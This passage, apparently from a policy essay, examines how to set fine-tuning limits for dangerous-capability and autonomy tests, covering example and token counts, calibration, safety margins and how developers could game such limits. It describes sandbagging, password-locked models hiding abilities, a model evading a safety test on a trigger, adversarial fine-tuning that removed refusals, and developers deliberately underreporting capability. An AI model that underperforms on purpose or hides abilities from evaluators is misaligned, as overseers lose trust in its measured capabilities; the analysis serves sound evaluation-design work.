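The result may not carry over to an autonomy test. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones often learn from fewer examples. They also lacked a large body of facts, which is the kind of thing a few examples are least able to teach. Persistence on a long task may be more like a habit. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment that filtered out of pretraining everything that would teach a model to work on its own. Such filtering would be hard because instructions, bug reports and accounts of people solving problems appear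 throughout ordinary text.

The filtered models also did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. None of the defences the researchers tried, including filtering combined with circuit-breaking, withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. An autonomy test usually gives the model a web browser or a set of files, so a tester who kept to the example limit could still supply the missing knowledge during the test.

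### What counts as one example

A limit of a thousand examples would be strict for one kind of test and loose for another, because examples vary in how much they contain. A thousand examples of 5,000 tokens each make 5 million tokens, which is one twenty-thousandth of the 100 billion tokens that a 1% compute share allowed for the 100-billion-parameter model. If each example were a million-token record of an agent's long day of work, a thousand of them would make a billion tokens. A thousand answers to four-option questions can carry at most 2,000 bits, about as much as three or four lines of text.

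The length of the training examples affects the result even when they are otherwise identical. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut off their examples at 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of them, the model scored 30.0% on the 2024 AIME. With the full examples, it scored 50.0%. The truncated examples often lacked the part where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, so the model had less practice at finishing its reasoning and giving an answer.

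The quality of the reasoning in the examples matters too. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced the solutions to its 1,000 questions with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and the fine-tuned model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality. A model trained on the best level scored about 15 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than one trained on the worst. When they trained their starting model on 100,000 examples from a large public dataset with much less careful solutions, its score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

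A limit on the number of examples also doesn't count the work of choosing them. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 from a pool of 59,029, looking for problems that were difficult, varied and well presented. Training on a random 1,000 from the pool gave a score of 36.7%, four problems below the result with the chosen set. Training on a set chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better on this test than the model before fine-tuning. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, so the carefully chosen 1,000 provided nearly all the benefit of the full pool. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and ran several strong models on them to find the hardest. A tester without such a pool, or the money to search it, would gain much less from the same number of examples.

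Someone can also design an example to contain as much information as possible. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single artificial problem combining several sciences improved a model's reasoning more than any natural problem the researchers tried, and more than some larger datasets did. If one problem can have the effect of thousands, a limit of 100 examples barely restricts what fine-tuning can do.

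In reinforcement learning, the number of examples leaves out most of the training. Wang and colleagues had the model attempt the sail problem 1,024 times at every step. The best score came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. If an attempt averaged 1,000 tokens, the model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of its own writing. Counting examples and counting tokens therefore put these training runs in a different order:

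| Training run | Examples | Tokens processed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the sail problem | 1 | About 1.9 billion | MATH500 score up from 36.0% to 74.0% |
| Imitation of the s1 solutions | 1,000 | About 24 million, in five passes | 2024 AIME score up from 26.7% to 50.0% |
| Biology documents for a filtered model | About 24,000 | 305 million | Substantial resistance to relearning |

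### Limits on tokens

A limit in tokens accounts for differences in example length, and an inspector can check it from the training log. The rule would have to specify whether a second pass through the same text counts again. Repeated passes probably should count, since they helped Greenblatt and colleagues elicit more from very few demonstrations, but counting only distinct tokens would more closely measure how much new material the model saw.

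It is harder to decide whether to count text that the model generates itself. If that text counts, a limit of 5 million tokens would allow 5,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, or fewer than five training steps on the sail problem. That would practically rule out reinforcement learning, even though the evidence so far suggests that it teaches less than imitating a stronger model does. A regulator could instead limit only the tokens from outside the model. The sail problem would then count as about a hundred tokens, and the s1 dataset as 4.7 million.

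Counting outside tokens would fit the purpose of the cap better than counting examples, but the rule would also need to limit attempts, to prevent very long runs of reinforcement learning. Neither count measures quality, so five million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would use as much of the allowance as five million tokens of a beginner's homework.

### Limits on content

A regulator could also restrict what the examples contain. The mildest restriction bars the test tasks themselves, as METR's protocol and Anthropic's 2023 policy did. A stricter one would bar any task that resembles the test. The tester could then, for example, train the model to write code and test it on managing a server.

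Elicitation often works under such a rule. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a locked model only on problems from one area of mathematics, its performance also recovered in the other areas, even when each area had its own password. When they locked a model on both coding and mathematics, training on one also unlocked the other. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that had not been locked. Training it on the sail problem, which is algebra, raised its score on number theory from 24.2% to 79.0%.

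But the restriction can be too strict. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a kind of problem outside the locked set wasn't very effective, and results on the multiple-choice exam varied by subject. A tester who had to avoid everything similar to the test might therefore miss a hidden ability, with no way to tell it from an absent one.

O'Brien and colleagues tested an even stricter version, although they were studying safeguards, not test rules. They fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no special connection to biology. Models in which circuit-breaking had suppressed the knowledge soon answered the dangerous questions again, while models trained on filtered data didn't improve. Text that contains almost nothing about a subject can't teach much about it, so a recovery after this kind of training is strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge, and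 clearer evidence than any limit on the number of examples gives.

A higher score isn't always a sign of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained some filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make the filtered-out knowledge harder to restore, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions. On the original version of the exam, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers used versions designed to reduce such shortcuts, but the problem evidently remained.

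For an autonomy test, it is hard to say which training material is unrelated to the ability, because almost any record of somebody completing a task on a computer contains some planning and some recovery from mistakes. A tester could instead limit the length of the practice tasks, for example by fine-tuning the model only on tasks that take a person ten minutes or less and then testing it on tasks that take a day. The practice would show the model how to use its tools, but success on the day-long tasks would depend mostly on what it could already do. This method would miss the ability in models that, like those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, need to see a few longer tasks before they chain their skills.

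Another possible rule allows training only on successful attempts by the original model. Greenblatt and colleagues came close to the locked models' full performance using demonstrations from the strong version of the same model. The model could have produced such examples itself, so training on them fits the definition of elicitation by probability almost exactly. But if the original model never succeeds, the tester has no examples to train on, and that may be the usual case on day-long tasks.

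Enforcing a rule about content also takes more judgement than checking a count. One person would need around 250 hours to read a thousand records of 5,000 tokens each, and about twelve hours to read fifty. The main benefit of a small limit on the number of outside examples may be that it keeps the dataset short enough for an inspector to read all of it and decide whether it teaches the test.

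## How a particular limit could be justified

A cap is easier to enforce if the dataset is small enough to read, but that doesn't settle whether the cap should be fifty examples or five hundred. Anthropic never explained its 1%, and Pistillo and Villalobos derived their 15% for another purpose. A regulator could instead set the cap to match the effort of a thief, customer or rival, or choose the number that works best on models whose abilities are already known. It could also keep the cap low and add a safety margin for improvements the test didn't include. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, favours matching a motivated bad actor, but says it "remains an open question" how much elicitation a dangerous-capability test needs.

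### Matching what an outsider could spend

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most dangerous performance a person could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might behave in real use, for instance if it holds back during tests.

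A developer estimates what attackers could do by appointing a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers. The estimate is sound if the red team has at least as much labour and skill as the attackers it represents. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it represents. If those attackers would have the resources to teach the model something new, the red team should do so too.

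When the worry is that a model is deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, fine-tuning only has to stop it from doing so, and an attacker's budget doesn't matter. Clymer thinks this would probably take few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. But if testers train the model directly on the task being tested, they may teach it that task. For example, Clymer thinks even GPT-2 could probably learn to evade a safety test whenever the year 2024 appears. A tight cap is therefore much better suited to countering sandbagging than to estimating what attackers could do.

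To apply its criterion that no other team should be able to improve the result quickly, METR proposed in its 2024 protocol that a full evaluation take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. A month seemed a tolerable delay to a launch or a training run, and ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, about as much as the smallest frontier developers could easily afford. These limits are based on what developers can tolerate, not on what someone who stole the model might spend. METR also argues that if a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month, probably nobody else will without a large effort, though it acknowledges that the team may have missed an easy trick.

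At the earlier price of $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $2 million would buy a third of the compute needed to pretrain the 100-billion-parameter example model. METR's figure also has to cover staff and test runs, so less would be left for fine-tuning.

Before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt to imitate a well-funded attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialist data and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

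The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they trained it with a web browser on public and internal datasets, and on laboratory protocols that another OpenAI model had added errors to. For hacking, they trained it in a command-line environment on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

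The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. It still found fewer errors in protocols than human experts. On the hardest hacking puzzles, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitation training and ways of choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field.

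Many of the hacking failures involved skills that an autonomy test would measure. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on hacking puzzles did little to fix this, since OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent. The same training budget might improve a model much more if it had never had such training.

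It is also hard to define an attacker who can pay for heavy fine-tuning but not for a new model. At the price used above, all of the example model's pretraining compute would cost $6 million, and $1 million would buy a sixth of it. This kind of attacker therefore makes sense only for much more expensive models, or if the attacker lacks the expertise to train a new model.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. One was to state what the study assumed about an attacker's compute, expertise and data, so even a careful study had at first left the attacker's budget unclear. METR also noted that the study didn't cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening safety with external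 testing* that it asked outsiders to review the fine-tuning because repeating it would have taken too many resources. A regulator that sets a cap by this method might have trouble finding anyone independent to check the result.

The start-up example matters because one organisation's fine-tuning can benefit everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who don't modify weights to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download. When the weights are public, the relevant budget is that of the best-funded group likely to release a modified version. For a model available only through a developer's service, the relevant limit may be whatever fine-tuning the service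 permits.

These actors differ in more than money. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, finances and time. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about these attributes implicit, and recommends stating them before an evaluation, much as medical researchers register the analysis plan for a trial. A cap in FLOP would represent little more than finances, and a skilled attacker with an ordinary budget could get more from the same compute than the tester does.

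Small compute budgets can have large effects. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker had eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, which would cost well under $100 to rent. With that budget, they raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent's success on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Of the five methods they studied, only training the model on its own successful attempts changed the weights. A cap on fine-tuning would not have restricted the other four, which included making more attempts and letting the agent rewrite its own prompts.

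### Calibrating on models with known abilities

A regulator could avoid guessing at attackers' budgets by trying several fine-tuning caps on models whose abilities it already knows. Suppose it has ten models that can do long tasks but don't by default, and ten that can't. It fine-tunes all twenty under a low, a medium and a high cap, then runs the autonomy test.

| Fine-tuning budget | Models with the ability that pass | Models without it that pass | Cost if a miss counts as 5 false alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms |
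|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Medium | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Large | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 | 7 |

A miss is a model that has the ability but fails the test. A false alarm is a model that lacked the ability and passes because the fine-tuning taught it. The small budget produces four misses, the medium budget produces one miss and one false alarm, and the large budget produces seven false alarms. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the small budget's errors are as bad as 20 false alarms, the medium budget's are as bad as 6, and the large budget's are as bad as 7, so the medium budget is best. The large budget is best if a miss is worse than six false alarms, for example if it is as bad as ten.

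To calibrate the limit, the regulator has to state how many products it would accept restricting needlessly to avoid missing one autonomous model. No experiment can determine that number, and companies have mostly avoided giving numbers for similar choices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

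The best budget also depends on how common the ability is among the models that will take the test. Suppose only 20 in every 100 have it, and the error rates stay the same. The small budget would then miss eight models, the medium budget would miss two and produce eight false alarms, and the large budget would miss none but produce 56 false alarms. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the totals are equivalent to 80, 28 and 56 false alarms, so the medium budget is now clearly best. The large budget would be better only if a miss counted as more than 24 false alarms.

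Ten models of each kind is also a very small sample. Even if testing with a given budget finds the ability in all ten models that have it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the regulator would need about 300 such models and no misses. It could make many versions of a few models, but those would probably share the same weaknesses and provide less evidence than 300 unrelated models.

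The known models also have to resemble the ones that will be tested. Researchers can make password-locked models and other models with hidden abilities, as in *The Elicitation Game*, and METR's guidelines suggest using a locked model to check a testing procedure. The abilities of such models may be easier to elicit than those of models that came to hold back by themselves, although Clymer thinks a few diverse examples would largely answer this worry. Researchers also can only check whether fine-tuning restores an ability they have already seen, so this kind of test wouldn't reveal that a model could do better than anyone has managed to make it do.

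Models known to lack the ability are probably harder to find. As with the control models for limited-parameter training, most of those available would be weaker models, which may learn slowly and so produce few false alarms. A regulator that calibrated the cap on them would set it too high for a strong model that has most of the necessary skills and needs only a little teaching. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are better examples, but there is no known equivalent for autonomy.

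Even with these problems, calibration is a better basis than an attacker's budget for a cap meant to separate elicitation from teaching, because it measures both kinds of mistake. It could also show that no cap works well. If the smallest budget that elicits the ability in nine of ten models that have it also teaches it to six of the ten that lack it, the regulator should probably choose a different kind of limit.

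### A low cap with a safety margin

A regulator could also cap fine-tuning tightly, which avoids most teaching, and adjust the score afterwards. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines take a similar approach to estimate what moderate further effort could achieve without making the tester do all of that work. Testers first give the model at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, then classify its remaining failures.

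Some failures, which METR calls spurious, have little to do with ability. The model might refuse on ethical grounds, or a software bug might cut off its instructions. The tester can correct such a failure by hand or count the attempt as a success. Other failures, such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious remedy. Testers should try to fix these on the practice tasks but leave them uncorrected in the test. Some failures also come from habits that help in one task and hurt in another. For example, the model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of time. Testers may correct these failures by hand, or treat them as real after a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks.

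Correcting failures by hand uses no fine-tuning, so a tester following these rules could manage with a lower cap. But someone has to decide which failures are spurious, and that decision can change the score as much as the fine-tuning does. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR also measured how large the margin might need to be. It tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 computer, research and reasoning tasks. The version with only pretraining succeeded on about 5%, and OpenAI's later training raised this to about 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score by another 8 points, to 38%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

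The right margin therefore depends on the model's earlier training. These results suggest a margin of about 34 points for a model that has only been pretrained, but 8 might be enough for one already trained as an agent. A single margin for both would either badly underestimate the pretrained model or penalise the one trained as an agent.

The 8-point gain is also uncertain, because METR gives each of the two scores a range of about 6 points either way. If the errors were independent, the gain would be somewhere between about −0.5 and 16.5 points. METR tested both versions on the same tasks, so the real range may be narrower. If the rules for autonomous models applied at a score of 50% and a model scored 40% under the cap, adding 8 points would leave it below the threshold, but adding 16.5 would put it above.

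A commenter on *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* proposed making this choice by predicting a range for a model's future capability and acting when the upper end of the 95% range crosses the threshold. A regulator using this rule would add the 16.5. Better measurements would shrink the margin, which would give developers a reason to pay for them. Stelling and colleagues also want margins in safety thresholds, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

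Percentage points don't carry over well from one set of tasks to another, so an autonomy test might use a margin in task length. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels, with tasks at each level taking about four times as long as those one level below. It adds the success rates at all the levels to get a number L, and the model's time horizon is then

H = 4^L minutes

Suppose further elicitation would add 8 percentage points at each of five levels. L would rise by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 4^0.4, so a one-hour horizon would become about 1.7 hours. With a gain of 26 points at each level, it would become about six hours. Nobody has shown that gains spread this evenly across task lengths.

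METR's measurements are out of date. They used GPT-4, a model from 2023, on tasks chosen to suit agents of that period, and METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. No one seems to have repeated the measurements like for like on a recent model. The hacking results for gpt-oss fit the pattern that a model already trained as an agent gains little from more training. However, Wei and colleagues got a large relative gain for very little money, partly with methods that didn't involve training, so it isn't safe to assume that the margin is always small.

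*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers a newer way to estimate a margin. It uses many models to estimate the score that the best post-trained ones reach at each level of pretraining compute. For most tasks, this upper boundary follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute and has stayed fairly stable over time. If the boundary for a model's compute were 60% and the model scored 45% under a tight cap, the regulator could add a margin of 15 points. But the boundary has kept moving for mathematical reasoning, and long autonomous tasks may behave the same way. It also reflects what developers have already tried, so it may miss gains from specialised training.

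A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* makes a related suggestion. Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, so models probably already perform close to their best on these tasks. To be cautious, the commenter would assume that better elicitation could bring a model up to the same level on messier tasks. If a model succeeds on 70% of day-long programming tasks and 40% of day-long office tasks, the margin for office work would be 30 percentage points. This method needs no extra fine-tuning, but it gives a useful limit only if the two kinds of task are about equally hard.

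A margin based on typical models can't protect against an unusual one. A password-locked model that scores near zero without its password may be very capable, and adding 8 or even 34 points to its score would still leave it looking weak. The cap therefore has to allow enough fine-tuning to break a deliberate lock, so that the margin covers only the ordinary gains that remain. This is a reason to use calibration and a margin together, with calibration on hidden-ability models setting the smallest cap the regulator can safely choose.

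### When attackers can afford to teach

The objection that victims don't care whether a model was taught is strongest when the attacker is well funded. At the price used above, $1 million would pay to train the example model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A tester whose cap prevents teaching could report a low score for a model that a thief could make dangerous by teaching it.

For models with published weights, Tse and colleagues say developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could make the model do by fine-tuning it, not what it can do on release. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to raise its dangerous abilities as far as they could, whether or not the training taught it something new.

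The best reply is that whoever sets the limit also has to decide who is responsible for the ability. If someone steals a model, then spends $900,000 on records of experts at work and $100,000 on training, much of the resulting ability probably comes from the records. The thief might have done nearly as well with another model, so it would be somewhat unfair to hold the original developer responsible.

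Wei and colleagues allow their imagined attackers no outside knowledge and no help from a stronger model, partly because either would make it unclear whether the risk came from the tested model or from the other source. They also note that US liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. That could make a developer responsible for some cheap and predictable teaching, but that responsibility would be harder to extend to a costly project using somebody else's data.

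A tester could find out how much the new model itself contributes by giving the same training to it and to an older model that anyone can already download. Suppose the new model's score rises from 30% to 70%. If the older model's score rises from 25% to 65%, restricting the new model would prevent little harm. If the older model reaches only 35%, the new model contributes a lot, even if the training taught both of them something. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models, but didn't have the capacity to fine-tune those models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one release looking important.

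The reply justifies limiting teaching when the test decides which rules apply to a product, especially if those rules carry strict liability. It doesn't justify using the same limit to decide whether to publish a model's weights or how well to guard them, because those decisions depend on what attackers can do, wherever the ability comes from. Aguirre's definition is an awkward case because it classifies products, but its use of the word "easily" means the limit would have to allow teaching that takes little effort.

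### A single score, a curve or expert judgement

A tester could avoid choosing one budget by reporting scores at several. Suppose two models each score 40% after $10,000 of fine-tuning, but after $100,000, one scores 43% and the other 75%. A test capped at $10,000 would miss this difference, but a published curve of score against budget would show that the second model needs much more caution. A regulator could use the score at a low budget to classify the product, and the score at an attacker's budget to decide how securely the developer must store the weights.

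The slope of the curve also helps in setting the safety margin. A curve that has been flat for some time suggests that modest extra effort won't add much, while one that is still rising shows that the cap stopped the test early. Neither is conclusive. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do. Every point on the curve is such a bound, and a better training method might raise all of them.

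Testers already draw similar curves. Wallace and colleagues plotted a biology score against the number of training steps. METR plotted success against the tokens its agents used and found that it had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. METR could work out the results for smaller budgets afterwards because it hadn't told the agents their token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) plots newer models' scores against tokens and finds large gains that vary sharply between benchmarks. It cautions that a weak gain may reflect the test's set-up, and that other tools or ways of using the compute might produce a larger one.

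Fine-tuning budgets are harder to vary than budgets for using a model. A tester can save copies of the model during one long training run and test each copy, but a copy saved after a tenth of the run probably isn't the best model that a tenth of the budget could produce, because somebody with only that budget would have chosen different examples and settings. Separate runs at each budget would be fairer but would cost more, and each would need repeating because results vary. Three runs each at $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 would cost $333,000 before any testing.

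How to interpret the curve also depends on how many failed attempts an attacker could tolerate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles at least once. That many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Evaluators plotting a curve for an autonomy test would therefore have to report both the number of attempts and the fine-tuning budget at each point.

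The alternative to both a capped score and a curve is to let experts decide without a fixed number. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. An expert can notice that a model failed because of a broken tool, or that the permitted number of examples wasn't enough. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. OpenAI's answers provided useful evidence that no fine-tuning budget would, and made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

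Outsiders can't easily check a judgement that isn't explained. OpenAI told METR that it decides whether a model has reached "High" capability through a "holistic process". It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR therefore considered its request for clear criteria only partly addressed. Tse and colleagues also recommend a holistic judgement about risk thresholds, which gives a developer room to consider the circumstances but means it can't know in advance how it will be judged.

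For a rule that carries strict liability, the most defensible approach is probably to mark the legally decisive budget on a published curve before testing begins. Experts would still have to choose the training data and explain the failures. Under METR's guidelines, testers should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team should try to improve it later. If other teams often succeeded, the regulator would have evidence that the cap or the margin was too low.

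## How a limit could be gamed

A developer that knows the fine-tuning limit before the test can plan around it. If it wants to sell its model as a tool, it has a reason to score low, which it can do by using the permitted fine-tuning badly. A developer that wants to build an agent has a reason to exceed the limit, which it can do by leaving some of the training out of the count. These problems need separate remedies, because stricter counting doesn't make testers try harder, and more effort from testers doesn't stop a developer from hiding training.

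### Scoring low on purpose

If a regulator asks why a developer stopped fine-tuning when it did, a cap lets the developer answer that it used the full allowance, even if the fine-tuning elicited very little of the model's capability.

A developer could game a limit by choosing fine-tuning data that produces a lower score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. All four datasets were made for training models to reason, so each would have been a defensible choice. If an autonomy test had a threshold of 50% and two such datasets gave scores of 43% and 57%, a developer could pick the one that gave 43%, and nobody could easily prove bad faith.

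Poor settings have a similar effect. A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high can damage it. A failed run is weak evidence of cheating, because honest testers have them too. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned dozens of models on many benchmarks and had to drop six because of anomalies, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

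A developer can also stop after one attempt. If a fine-tuning run brings out a hidden ability 60% of the time, a single run misses it 40% of the time, but three runs all miss it only about 6% of the time. Worse, a developer could make five runs in private and submit the lowest score, which would look to the regulator like one honest attempt.

A model might itself resist the training, and a tight cap on fine-tuning could make this resistance harder to detect. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists deliberate underperformance as a risk.

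### A required minimum of effort

A regulator could set a minimum amount of fine-tuning as well as a maximum. A minimum stated only in FLOP would be nearly useless, because a developer could meet it by training on bad data. The rule would have to state what testers must try.

For example, the minimum could require eight runs: three learning rates on each of two datasets, plus two repeats of the best combination. If the 1% cap applied to each run separately, the tester could use 8% of the original training compute. If the cap covered all eight together, each run of the 100-billion-parameter example model would get about 12.5 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A demanding minimum can therefore conflict with a tight maximum, especially when elicitation needs long runs of reinforcement learning.

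The minimum should also cover aids that involve no fine-tuning, since the cap doesn't restrict them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites researchers who improved results on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. A developer that left these out could follow a fine-tuning rule and still report a misleadingly low score.

A minimum based on results would be harder to fake. A regulator could require the tester to first show that the planned fine-tuning unlocks a password-locked copy of the model, which would expose an ineffective dataset or learning rate. But building the locked copy takes extra work. A developer could also use a weaker procedure on the real model than on the locked copy, so an inspector would have to compare the two training logs.

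*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative safety margins. A regulator could make these larger when the tester has done less elicitation. A margin of 20 percentage points after one run, but only 8 after all eight, would give developers a reason to elicit properly. It would also penalise small developers that can't afford eight runs.

### Letting the evaluator do the fine-tuning

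A more direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer do the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues have shown how this could work for ordinary benchmarks. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 open models on the same data. They tried three learning rates each time and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

The researchers wanted to compare models fairly. They measured how closely the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Equal preparation raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. If ties are ignored, this means that two benchmarks typically put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Much of the disagreement between ordinary scores therefore came from differences in preparation, and an evaluator who prepares every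 model removes most of what a developer could gain by preparing its own model badly.

The cost would be much higher for an autonomy test. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. For a model that cost $100 million to train, using a full 1% allowance would cost about $1 million, not counting staff or the test itself. The evaluator would also need either a copy of the model's weights, which makes theft easier, or a way to train them on the developer's machines, which leaves the evaluator partly dependent on the developer.

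Using the same reference dataset for every model would make evaluators easier to supervise and stop them from favouring anyone. But a good dataset is hard to find. Wang and Heckel point out that the data supplied for tuning models on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, is mostly reading comprehension. A dataset can also suit one model better than another, and a published one may end up in the next model's pretraining data. Keeping the dataset secret would prevent such leaks, but then a developer couldn't challenge a dataset that put its model at an unfair disadvantage.

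Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no data. It uses reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, where it rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. The choice of the first question changed the results by less than 1%. The method isn't suitable for an autonomy test because it trains on the test questions, which METR's protocol and Anthropic's 2023 policy both ruled out. Also, a task like repairing a server has no single short answer that could recur across many attempts.

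### Building an agent and calling it elicitation

A regulator also has to decide how much a developer may fine-tune a model that has passed as a tool before the model needs a new test. The obvious choice is the cap on fine-tuning in the original test, since that test has already tried that much. A developer that wants an agent would then try to keep its training below the limit or use training that doesn't count toward it. The one-third threshold in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) wouldn't stop this, because it applies only to companies that modify somebody else's model.

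The simplest trick is for a developer to describe agent training as preparation for a test, then sell the resulting model. A rule could exempt pre-test fine-tuning from the count only if the developer never deploys the fine-tuned copy and doesn't reuse its weights or outputs. The developer would lose some useful work, and an inspector would have to check that it had gone back to the model as it was before that fine-tuning.

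#### Splitting one run into several

Suppose the developer wants to use 3.6% of the original compute for agent training, about the share DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A single run of that size would exceed a 1% per-run cap, but the developer could stay under it by splitting the training into four runs of 0.9% each.

The remedy is to add the runs' compute together, as Pistillo and Villalobos do for their 15% threshold. The total should include parallel runs, because a developer could train four copies at 0.9% each and average their weights. The European Commission's guidelines already count the compute used to produce all the weights that go into such a merged model.

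Cumulative counting also includes harmless work. A developer that uses 0.1% a month to correct facts and translation errors would reach the cap in ten months, even though its model was no more autonomous. A new test at that point could reset the count, but this would mean testing many models that had hardly changed.

Cloud companies could provide an outside check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a customer's total compute use is an upper bound on any single job it ran. The total is also an upper bound on several jobs combined. If the developer of the example model had used only 3 × 10²² FLOP on one cloud, half of its 1% allowance, it couldn't have exceeded the cap there, however it divided the runs. A total above the cap would prove little, because it might include ordinary use of the model. The check also fails if the developer has its own data centre or uses several providers.

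#### Moving task data into pretraining

A developer could put the agent records into the last stretch of pretraining. Suppose it has 300 billion tokens of them. Fine-tuning on them would take 3% of the example model's training compute, three times the cap. Moving them into pretraining would keep them from counting toward the cap at all, and would raise the total to 10.3 trillion tokens and the allowance for later fine-tuning to 103 billion.

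Developers already include task-relevant data in pretraining for ordinary reasons. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a growing set of techniques for doing this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as malpractice, but they argue that it may explain why some families of models seem better than others.

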